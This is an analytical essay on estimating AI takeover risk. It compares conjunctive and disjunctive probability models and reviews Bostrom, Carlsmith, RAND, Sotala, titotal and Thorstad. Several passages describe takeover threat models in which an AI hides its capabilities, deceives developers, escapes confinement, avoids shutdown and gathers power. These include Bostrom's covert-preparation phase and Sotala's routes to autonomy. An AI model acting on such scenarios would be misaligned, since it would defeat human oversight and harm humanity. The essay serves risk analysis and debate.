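# Does an AI takeover need every step to succeed, or only one route? Conjunctive and disjunctive estimates of the risk

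## How steps and routes combine in an estimate of AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans cannot win it back. This has never happened, so forecasters cannot calculate its probability from past cases. Some forecasters estimate the probability of the whole event directly. Others split it into parts, estimate the probability of each part and combine the estimates, so their result depends heavily on how the parts fit together. If a takeover requires every step in a series to succeed, adding a step lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. If any one of several routes would be enough, adding a route tends to raise it. For example, three independent parts that each have a 50% chance of succeeding give a one in eight chance of takeover if all three are required, but seven in eight if any one is enough.

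### What counts as a takeover

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and humanity loses its own power as a result. This excludes cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power over everyone else, and cases where AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand or steer it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another slow process, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, and human influence weakens without any abrupt seizure. Including that process in a takeover estimate is partly a matter of choice, since its end state could look much the same. An estimator who includes it adds a route and should raise the estimated probability.

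An estimate also has to specify the outcome, since a takeover need not kill anyone. Of the kinds of disempowerment Bales distinguishes, the closest to the definition above is disenfranchisement, in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance that humanity fails to "survive", and they count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy as failures. They do not count a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Such a world would be a takeover, so their figure and a takeover estimate measure different events and can differ without any disagreement.

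### When every step must succeed

A step is an event that must happen for a takeover, or for one route to it, to succeed. A list of conditions is conjunctive when the outcome requires all of them: A and B and C. The chain rule gives the probability of such an outcome:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

"P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming that A has happened. Suppose A is that developers build a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals they did not intend), B is that the system gets copies of itself running on computers outside their control, and C is that those copies withstand every human attempt to shut them down. The second factor, P(B given A), is then the chance that the system escapes once developers have built it. The third, P(C given A and B), is the chance that its copies withstand shutdown once it has escaped. An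 AI that got past one set of safeguards is probably more capable or faces more careless opponents than average, and either would make the next step easier.

Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, and dependent otherwise. The chain rule holds in both cases, but for independent events P(B given A) is just P(B), so three independent steps at 50% each give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Suppose instead that success at the first step raises the probability of the second to 80%, and success at both raises the probability of the third to 80%. The product is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%. If the three steps always succeed or fail together, it is 50%. An estimator who multiplies unconditional probabilities when success at some steps makes the others more likely will therefore get a result that is too low, which is part of the error known as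 the multiple-stage fallacy.

If a takeover requires every step, it can be no more probable than the least probable step, however the steps depend on one another. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives this as a property of all conjunctive models. But a long list of steps does not necessarily make the combined probability small. The forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* gives the example of ten conditions at 99% each, whose combined probability is about 90% even if they are independent.

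### When one route is enough

A route is a way of gaining control that would be enough by itself, and it usually has several steps. A list of conditions is disjunctive when the outcome requires at least one of them (A or B or C). Sotala applies the term to AI in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*: things could go wrong in several ways, and any one of them could lead to disaster.

Adding up the probabilities of the routes does not work, because more than one of them can succeed. An earlier blog post by Sotala (2016), *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, has four scenarios in which AI systems gain a decisive advantage over humans, and he points out that they are not mutually exclusive: an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could also find a way to make itself far more powerful at a stroke. Three routes at 50% would sum to 150%. The way round this is to work from failure,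 since a takeover fails to happen only if every route fails:

P(at least one of A, B, C) = 1 − P(A, B and C all fail)

If three independent routes to takeover each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If the routes depend on one another, the chain rule gives the chance that all three fail as the chance that A fails, times the chance that B fails given that A did, times the chance that C fails given that both did. If one route's failure is a sign that human defences are good, the later failures become more likely. If the later failures have a probability of 80% each, the chance that all three routes fail is 32%, and the chance of a takeover is 68%. Routes that share a condition, such as the existence of a misaligned system, are dependent in this way because they all fail when the condition is absent.

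If the three routes always succeed or fail together, the probability that at least one succeeds is 50%, the same as for three required steps. So the gap between 12.5% and 87.5% depends as much on the assumption of independence as on the choice between "and" and "or". If we know only that each of three events has a probability of 50%, the probability that all of them happen is between 0 and 50%, and the probability that at least one happens is between 50% and 100%.

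The rule for "at least one" also assumes that AI systems can try every route. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats the case where only one route can be tried as a separate structure, using examples from cyberattacks. An attacker trying to get into a network can both deceive staff and exploit a software flaw. An attacker trying to get data out can tunnel it through the network's own traffic or have an insider carry it on a USB stick, but cannot switch after choosing one because of the risk of exposure. If three routes each have a 50% chance of success and the attacker can try only one, the overall chance is 50%, not the 87.5% given by the "at least one" rule. Similarly, if a failed takeover attempt would alert humans and lead them to shut the systems down, an AI could try a later route only if it had not already failed at an earlier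 one.

Any list of routes may also be incomplete. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens in a way nobody listed. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and say that they do not claim to have covered every path. That shortcut is tolerable for cyberattacks, where analysts can check a list against thousands of past incidents, but less so for takeover, where no such check exists.

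### Most real cases are mixed

Lists of conditions are rarely purely conjunctive or purely disjunctive. The EA Forum entry calls both models simplifications and describes a mixed case, in which a disaster occurs if conditions one and two both hold, or if condition three does.

The same events can give very different estimates depending on how they are arranged into steps and routes. Suppose a takeover requires three steps, each step can be achieved in three ways, and each way has an independent 50% chance of working. Each step then has an 87.5% chance of success, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875, or about 67%. If the same nine events instead form three routes of three steps each, each route has a 12.5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 33%.

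| Structure (all events independent, 50% each) | Calculation | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Three required steps | 0.5³ | 12.5% |
| Three sufficient routes | 1 − 0.5³ | 87.5% |
| Three required steps, three ways to achieve each | (1 − 0.5³)³ | about 67% |
| Three sufficient routes, three steps in each | 1 − (1 − 0.5³)³ | about 33% |

The last two rows differ because of what an AI can carry over from one step to the next. In the 67% case, success at the first step by any method opens up every method for the second, so there are 27 possible routes. In the 33% case there are only three, and a failure at any step ends that route. Money fits the 67% case because an AI can spend it on almost any later plan, while groundwork for one particular weapon is closer to the 33% case.

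*AI doom is not only disjunctive* applies a mixed structure to AI itself. Its author lists four conditions for a disaster from any single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), that is, AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and puts rough figures on them for the first such project:

- the system is goal-directed in a way that would give it an incentive to take over if it were misaligned (35%);
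- its developers fail to align it, given the condition above (25%);
- it gains access to real-world resources, given both of those (75%);
- it is powerful enough to succeed, given all of the above (80%).

The product is 5.25% for a single project. Even much more pessimistic inputs (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%) give only about 45%. But there will be many projects, and a disaster in any one of them is enough, so the author puts the combined risk at about 25%.

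The step from 5.25% to 25% is a judgement, and the post gives no calculation for it. If every project carried an independent 5.25% risk, five or six projects would bring the total to about 25%. The author expects far more projects than that, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and the risk per project to fall as developers get better at alignment and monitoring. Both effects lower the total, so 25% is reasonable if they are strong but much too low if they are weak. The inputs for the first project, which the author describes as off the top of the head, matter less to the total than the assumptions about later projects.

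### The two forms are mirror images

If a takeover needs every step to succeed, stopping any one step prevents it, but if any one of several routes is enough, prevention means blocking them all. This is because "not (A and B and C)" is equivalent to "not A, or not B, or not C", so a conjunctive description of takeover is also a disjunctive description of its prevention, and vice versa. Safety engineers routinely use this equivalence. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, treats the "success tree" as the fault tree's logical complement.

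In the worked example, three required steps, each with a 50% chance of failing, give a 12.5% chance of takeover. The chance of prevention is therefore 87.5%, which is the chance that at least one step fails. The 67% and 33% in the table are complements for the same reason.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by considering four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity, or humans can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability with the chain rule, multiplying each safeguard's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance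 of destruction is 6.25%.

Rewriting an estimate in its mirror form cannot change the probability if the inputs describe the same beliefs. It does change the questions the estimator has to answer, and people may answer some of them better than others. The claim that preventing a takeover requires "only one failure" applies to a single attempt. A ban or a shutdown that stops one misaligned system this year has to stop the next one as well, so over many attempts the defenders again need every defence to hold.

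### Premises, plan steps and requirements for survival

Arguments over whether AI risk is "conjunctive" often go wrong because people are counting different things. One person may be counting the premises in the argument for the risk, another the steps in the AI's plan, and another the things humans must get right to survive.

The best-known estimate built from a list of premises is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplies the conditional probabilities of six premises (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to reach about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Some of the premises are not about what an AI does, such as the premise that building systems with certain advanced abilities will become possible and financially feasible. The summary table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023)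 shows that the takeover itself is a single premise, which is that some of the AI systems' power-seeking will scale to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

That premise covers everything the AI would have to do. The plan might take two hundred steps, or only two if humans had by then put AI systems in charge of armies and large parts of the economy. The number of premises in Carlsmith's list doesn't indicate how many steps the AI would need, so it is a misreading to conclude from the six premises that an AI would need six strokes of luck.

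An estimate can also count the requirements for survival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2022 model is the EA Forum entry's example of a disjunctive model, argues that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid ruin, and that a failure in any of them could be fatal. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* agrees that many of Soares's requirements are uncertain, but puts one of them above 95% given that the others hold, and considers another basically met already. Adding requirements that are almost certain to be met hardly changes the result. In discussions recorded in *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, participants wanted estimates to balance the pessimistic view that survival is conjunctive against the optimistic view that it is disjunctive. That seems a sensible check on one's inputs, though logic alone can't determine how much weight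 either view deserves.

A single takeover attempt may need dozens of steps to succeed, while human survival may need dozens of precautions because they have to cover every attempt. It helps to ask which factor new evidence would change. Evidence that long plans tend to break down bears on Carlsmith's fifth factor, the 40% probability that power-seeking scales to disempowerment. If he halved that factor in response and left the others unchanged, his total would fall from about 5% to about 2.5%.

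## Listing the steps that any takeover must complete

The case for treating takeover as conjunctive is that some AI system would have to aim at taking control, become capable enough, acquire the means, get past human attempts to stop it and then keep control. Anyone who estimates the risk this way has to show that every listed step is required, but published lists tend to mix required steps with details of one particular scenario.

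### The four phases of Bostrom's scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known plan for an AI takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a single superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans, with no equals, and assumes for the moment that it wants power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists four phases.

In the first, "pre-criticality", research must produce a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence but still needs human programmers to do most of the work. In the second, "recursive self-improvement", the AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers, and its improvements to itself produce an intelligence explosion. The gains must not run out early, and they must give the AI abilities that matter in a conflict. Bostrom names six such abilities, which he calls "superpowers": amplifying its own intelligence,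 strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

The third phase is "covert preparation". The AI forms a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and hides how capable it has become. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it has to persuade them to connect it or find a security hole. It then gathers computing power and money, and it needs some way to act in the physical world, such as hijacked robots, human collaborators or services it can buy. It has to do all of this without being detected. In the last phase, "overt implementation", the AI no longer needs secrecy. It might start with a strike that kills people, which has to overcome whatever defences remain.

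If the phases form a chain, the scenario fails when any one of them fails. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis answers that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and he asks whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. This is a reason to doubt that self-improvement leads automatically to superpowers, though it doesn't show that the gain in power would be too small.

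Bostrom also offers alternatives within the phases. An AI that cannot persuade people to release it from confinement may be able to hack its way out, and one that cannot hijack robots can pay people instead. The scenario therefore resembles a series of required steps with several ways to complete each, which can be much more probable than a series with only one way to complete each step.

### What an extinction attempt would need

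In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a more sceptical analysis, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer explains that he, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, by trying to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, and did not consider whether it would want to.

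The RAND team found that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways the study considered that AI could cause a nuclear war. Governments could include AI in their decision-making about the weapons, AI could deceive the people who control them, or it could gain unauthorised control itself. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

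Pathogens were harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The team did not rule out extinction by this route but could not determine whether it was likely.

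The team judged that people would survive even an accelerated version of today's warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases would leave nowhere habitable. The team accepted this as an extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

From these cases the team drew four requirements:

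- the AI has an objective to cause extinction;
- it gains control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- it can persuade or deceive humans into helping, and can hide its actions for long enough;
- it can keep running without humans to maintain it.

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of the four requirements would fail. That claim is purely conjunctive, although the team put no probabilities on the requirements and was sceptical that such figures help policymakers. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally. He rejects halting AI development as a precaution because people would lose too many of AI's likely benefits, but he supports research on AI safety.

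The study's strongest result is that killing everyone is much harder than causing a catastrophe. Its verdicts on the separate means are weaker evidence, because an attacker could combine them. The study includes an example, reported by The Sociable, in which a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The word "conclusively" also matters, because a team can fail to find a conclusive threat without ruling out a considerable probability of extinction.

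### Why extinction is a different outcome from takeover

Even if all four of RAND's requirements hold for extinction, they do not carry over to takeover. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, but an AI could take control without doing either.

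The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) is that an AI could take over without killing everyone, since conquerors seldom wipe out the population of the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of its population of 9 million. The Observatory adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any span of time, if it wanted to.

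The Rotterdam figures show that winning control can take far fewer deaths than RAND's scenarios require. But they leave out the German army that was already in the country, and the Allies ended the occupation five years later. A takeover has to be permanent, so the rulers would have to keep control of billions of living people who might resist, a problem that extinction avoids. But extinction doesn't guarantee a takeover either. An AI that killed everyone with a pathogen would control nothing if it then stopped working because nobody was left to run the power stations.

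An estimator therefore cannot use the probability of extinction as the probability of takeover, or vice versa. A takeover need not meet RAND's first and fourth requirements for extinction, because an AI could seek control without wanting to cause extinction and could let people keep maintaining its hardware.

### A sceptic's list: experiments, mistakes and discovery

The pseudonymous essayist titotal has argued that takeover plans contain steps their inventors overlook. *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, a set of summaries of the essays, starts with what an AI could work out by computation alone. Known methods cannot guarantee 1% accuracy in calculating the band gap (a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity) of an arbitrary material. Other problems in computational physics differ in difficulty by many orders of magnitude, so an AI might solve one and fail at the next.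 Many practical tasks also depend on facts about a specific case. For example, however intelligent an AI is, it probably cannot work out someone's password on its first try.

If so, many proposed plans would need extensive experimentation. Experiments take time and produce mistakes, and people may notice them, all of which gives humans a better chance of foiling the attempt. A plan like "design the weapon, then use it" would therefore include a long period of testing between the two steps, during which humans could discover and stop it.

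A further essay by titotal (2024), *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, adds competition from other AI systems. Faulty or mediocre systems might attack too early and fail, like the video-game player the essay is named after. Such a "warning shot" could frighten governments into cooperating before a better system was ready. Writers on existential risk usually concentrate instead on the most capable AI and its one critical attempt. titotal describes the essay as speculation about technology that does not yet exist, and its simulations as illustrations.

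According to the sceptic's list, to take over, an AI must gather the information it cannot compute, run the necessary experiments, recover from its errors before anyone works out what it is doing, and finish before another system's failed attempt puts humans on guard.

Seth Herd gives the strongest reply in a comment on *The bullseye framework*, titotal's broader case against AI doom. Herd grants that the arguments support longer timelines and a lower probability of doom. But he objects that titotal has argued against many particular doom scenarios without presenting a scenario in which humanity survives in the long term. Herd thinks humanity has a chance but does not succeed by default.

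Herd is right about the particular scenarios, but it is less clear that a sceptic has to describe a scenario in which humanity survives. If every possible takeover needed a long series of risky experiments, that alone would make takeover improbable. The disagreement depends on whether every takeover needs them. A plan built on new molecular technology almost certainly would, but one built on money, hired help and political influence would need less research because it relies mostly on methods that humans have already tried on one another. The AI would still have to find out how particular people and institutions react.

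Delay may also matter less to an AI than to a human conspirator. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a system that does not age could plan over spans that humans barely consider, and might prefer a restrained, covert approach. However, a thirty-year plan also gives investigators thirty years to discover it, during which cruder systems might attack too early.

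### Testing whether a step is necessary

The estimator can check whether takeover requires each step on a list by trying to describe a takeover that lacks it. If that is easy, the step belongs to one story or route, and the estimator should not multiply the estimate for takeover as a whole by its probability. The estimator can then look for a more general step that this one helped to complete.

Bostrom notes that an AI could hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets or bias the flow of information, and would then have no need to invent a new weapon. The list of steps that any takeover must complete should therefore include "has some means of acting on the world" rather than "invents a new weapon".

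| Listed step | Could a takeover happen without it? | More general step |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement (Bostrom) | Yes, if human researchers build sufficiently capable systems themselves | AI systems, alone or together, are capable enough to win control |
| An objective to cause extinction (RAND) | Yes, if the AI wants control and has a use for living people | At least one such system acts to gain control |
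| Escape from an isolated computer (Bostrom) | Yes, if developers connect the system to the internet themselves | The AI has some means of acting on the world |
| Secrecy until the AI is ready (Bostrom, RAND) | Yes, if people see the danger and cannot agree on a response | Humans fail to stop the attempt |
| Extensive experiments (titotal) | Yes, if the plan uses methods that already work | The plan survives what the AI could not know in advance |
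| Running without human maintainers (RAND) | Yes, if people continue to do the maintenance | Control lasts |

The general steps in the last column reduce to about five: an AI is capable of a takeover, it attempts one, it has the means, humans fail to stop it, and the result is permanent. The fourth step includes having a plan that survives the unknowns. The steps depend heavily on one another, so an estimator should judge each one assuming the earlier ones hold.

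The more general a step is, the surer one can be that every takeover needs it, but the harder it is to estimate. "The AI escapes from an isolated computer" is a fairly definite event, and security specialists could say something useful about it. "Humans fail to stop the attempt" is certainly necessary, but it contains most of what people disagree about. The most general step, "the takeover succeeds", passes the test perfectly but is no help in making an estimate. A sensible choice is the most specific wording that still passes.

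Which steps are necessary also depends on the definition of takeover. If an estimate includes humans slowly losing influence as AI replaces them, then takeover doesn't require any system to act to gain control. Some steps are almost necessary. If nine-tenths of the probability of takeover comes from scenarios that involve secret preparation, then ruling out secret preparation removes nine-tenths of the estimate, which is nearly as useful to a critic as ruling out a strictly necessary step.

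### One story and the whole class of takeovers

Bostrom reproduces a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that shows how little a single story can establish. An AI learns to design proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA and post it to customers. It then pays, blackmails or deceives one person to get them to mix the contents of the vials. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine that accepts instructions, and the AI uses this to build better machines until it has advanced nanotechnology.

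This story has five steps. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of about 3%, and a reader who doubts the chemistry will estimate a much lower one. Bostrom warns against fixating on the details, which he calls unknowable and meant only as illustration. He expects that a superintelligence could find a better plan than any human can.

Takeover in general includes this story and every other way AI systems could gain control, so it must be at least as probable as the story and may be far more probable. Suppose each of the five general steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones. The chance that all five happen is then about 33%, more than ten times the figure for the story. The 80% is arbitrary, but the example shows that one can consistently think every detailed scenario is very unlikely and takeover is not.

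This limits how much refuting one scenario should lower an estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 20%, with 3 percentage points coming from the mail-order story, should drop to about 17.5% on learning that the story is impossible (17 points out of the remaining 97). The drop should be larger if the refutation also applies to other scenarios. For example, if the protein step fails because no AI can design complex technology without years of experiments, every plan that depends on new technology becomes less likely too.

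An appeal to the whole class of takeover scenarios is easy to abuse, though. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* pairs a takeover narrative with a list of dangerous capabilities. It calls the narrative one of many possible ways a takeover may happen, and claims that scenarios like it become possible once AI systems have those capabilities. It is reasonable to rest the argument on the capabilities rather than the story, but this doesn't show that a takeover is likely. The probability assigned to the class still needs support. If one scenario after another fails for the same reason, a defender who says only that there must be others is no longer responding to the evidence.

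### Critics look for the weakest step

A takeover can be no more probable than its least probable necessary step. Someone arguing that takeover is likely therefore has to defend every necessary step, while a critic only has to show that one is improbable, so critics naturally pick the one that looks weakest.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) does this for the step in which AI systems try to gain control. He first lists several points where a critic could attack Carlsmith's argument, including whether sufficiently powerful systems are feasible by 2070 and whether humans losing power would be a catastrophe. He then focuses on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. This idea supports two of Carlsmith's six premises.

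Thorstad separates three claims about power-seeking that people often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument for AI risk needs the third claim. Thorstad is sure that money would serve many of his own goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

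One common argument for the third claim is that developers will deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. Training can reward the wrong behavior, as when an agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. It can also produce goals that fit only the training environment, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignored the chests. But an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, and nobody would fear it. Takeover requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares enough about something else to outweigh that concern. In Thorstad's view, the known examples fall far short of this, and many involve very simple systems.

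He adds that language models understand moral reasons well enough to avoid such errors. He gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right reasons. This is his weakest evidence, because recognising a harm in conversation is easier than avoiding it as an agent with tools, a long task and a strong incentive to cut corners.

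The other argument is a mathematical one from Turner and colleagues (2021), who studied an agent moving between a finite set of states, each with a reward. They measured a state's power by how well the agent could expect to do from there when its rewards are uncertain, and proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. In one example, the agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms, each with three states. If shutdown has a reward of 3 and every other state has a reward of 2 or less, the agent will shut down. But shutdown is only one state and the rooms contain six, and if the 3 is swapped with the reward of any of those six, the agent may go there instead. Turner and colleagues conjectured from such results that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

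Thorstad raises three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without disempowering humanity. Second, the result depends on how one draws the states. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the same theorem favours entering the network. Either this offers an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would see that the harmless states are all much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Third, shuffled rewards are not the rewards a trained agent might easily have had. A decently raised person is unlikely to rob an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

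The objections to the theorem seem right, since counting reward functions can't replace evidence about what training produces. But they don't defeat the case for takeover. Thorstad claims only that leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which could still be true. Someone who put the probability of this step at 50% because of those arguments should lower it. Lowering it to 10% would cut the whole estimate to a fifth of its previous value if nothing else changed. How far to lower it depends on other evidence about how trained systems behave.

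He also attacks a stronger claim than a takeover requires. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, but a takeover needs only one sufficiently capable system, or one group of them, to make the attempt. If 999 out of a thousand such systems had no interest in power, the one that sought it would still satisfy this step, though it might have to overcome the other 999 as well as the humans.

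## Listing the alternative routes and testing whether they are separate

The case for treating takeover as disjunctive began as a reply to critics. They often describe AI risk as a single story, in which an AI escapes from its developers, becomes powerful without anyone noticing and then takes over the world, and they conclude that too many steps have to succeed. In his 2016 blog posts, Sotala argues in reply that an AI could complete each step in several ways. How much this raises the probability of takeover depends on whether those ways can fail separately.

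### How an AI could become powerful enough

Sotala describes four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to achieve complete world domination:

- a hardware overhang, in which computers become powerful enough for general intelligence before anyone has the software, so that whoever writes it can run thousands or millions of AIs at once;
- a speed explosion, in which machines design faster machines, which then need less time to design the next generation;
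- an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still;
- a gradual shift of power, in which companies automate more and more work because machines do it more cheaply, until AI systems run large parts of society and may not stay docile.

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala's summary of his 2018 chapter, adds the idea of crucial capabilities, the abilities an AI would need to take over the world. An AI better than humans at everything could presumably take over, but so could one that had only these capabilities. Sotala concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and says that others no doubt exist. How good the AI would have to be depends on its opponents. For example, the level of skill in biological warfare that would pose a major risk depends on how well the world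 can defend itself against pathogens.

Bostrom's six "superpowers", which range from hacking to making money, are not independent, although they also look like separate sources of power. An AI that could greatly amplify its own intelligence could probably use that intelligence to acquire the other five. Bostrom's standard for the superpowers is higher than Sotala's.

Sotala's lower standard makes it easier to mix takeovers with lesser disasters. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of serious worldwide harm with ten million or more deaths. An AI with a major advantage but not a decisive one could kill millions of people without taking over, which should count towards an estimate of catastrophe but not of takeover. The disorder might still make a later takeover more likely by leaving institutions less able to deal with the next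 AI that got out of control.

### How an AI could gain the freedom to act

Developers might try to confine a dangerous AI. It could escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness, although Sotala thinks cautious designers may be able to prevent this. People might also release it on purpose. A company could put an AI in charge because its competitors had done so. He points to automated trading, where firms trust software with enormous sums even though a glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Others might release an AI because they thought confinement was wrong, were confident that the AI was safe, or were dying or losing a war and saw it as their only hope. The 2018 chapter adds criminals and terrorists to the list of people who might release one.

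An AI could also gain control without leaving confinement. If its advice had always been good, employees might follow it automatically, since anyone who overruled it would be blamed if doing so turned out to be a mistake. Sotala notes that some missile-defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Of these possibilities, release for economic reasons is now the easiest to imagine, because companies sell AI agents that act on the internet by themselves. This makes it more probable that an AI gains autonomy, but it also makes the other possibilities less important. If one way of gaining autonomy has a 95% chance, all the others together can add at most five percentage points to the probability of that step.

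The number of AI systems matters too. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, thinks one project is unlikely to stay far ahead for long because competition is fierce. In a journal entry under the name xuenay (2016), he adds that a single AI is more likely if the rise to great power takes only a few months, and that successfully confining an AI could lead to more of them by giving other projects time to catch up. A measure that closes one route, such as confinement, can therefore help to open another.

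### Options for a step are not whole routes

Sotala's summary table has nine sources of power, nine ways of gaining autonomy and a choice between one AI and several, which makes 162 combinations. These combinations share most of their parts, so they are not independent routes. If they were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 80%. Using that figure would commit the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, which is getting too high a probability by listing many routes and treating them as more separate than they are.

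Two scenarios that Sotala builds from the table show how the combinations work. In one, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that remains officially confined. The AI secretly sabotages rival projects until Google is the dominant world power. In the other, many developers build AIs that aren't very capable, and each AI attacks early because a stronger one might act first. Society contains them, but only after they have done catastrophic damage. Only the first scenario could end in takeover, so a list of takeover routes should leave out the second.

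The table is best read as a set of options for completing required steps. An AI needs some source of power and some freedom to act, and it must use them against human wishes. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, similarly divides its scenario into three parts. AI systems with goals come to outperform humans at many valuable tasks, their performance allows them to take control, and they want a different future from the one humans want. The fast, slow and more specific versions are all sub-scenarios of this one. Adding another version makes the second part easier to satisfy, but not the third.

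### Several advantages that would each be enough

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works, makes a stronger disjunctive claim about capability in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He expects AI that can match human reasoning across all the hard sciences to vastly outperform human scientists, either immediately or very soon after it is built. He argues that many advantages "individually suffice" for this, including speed, mathematical ability, the ability to use more hardware and skill at improving that hardware. By contrast, several things would have to hold at once for AI to stay near human level long enough for people to adapt.

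He gives several reasons to expect a large gap. Evolution did not select human brains for science. People can barely multiply small numbers in their heads, while an AI might hold thousands of mathematical structures in its working memory. He also cites Go, where AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year.

These are good reasons to doubt that human ability is a natural ceiling, but Bensinger's four advantages are routes only to better science. His argument for takeover also depends on better science giving the AI a decisive advantage, developers being unable to aim the AI at the goals they intend, and an AI with other goals seeking control. In the previous section's example of five general steps, each with an 80% chance, making the capability step certain would raise the chance of takeover only from about 33% to 41%.

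The four advantages might also fail together. If titotal is right that many plans depend on slow experiments, then faster thinking, better mathematics and more hardware would all be held back by the wait for results. Chemists have to wait for each reaction, so they can't run trials the way a Go program plays millions of games against itself.

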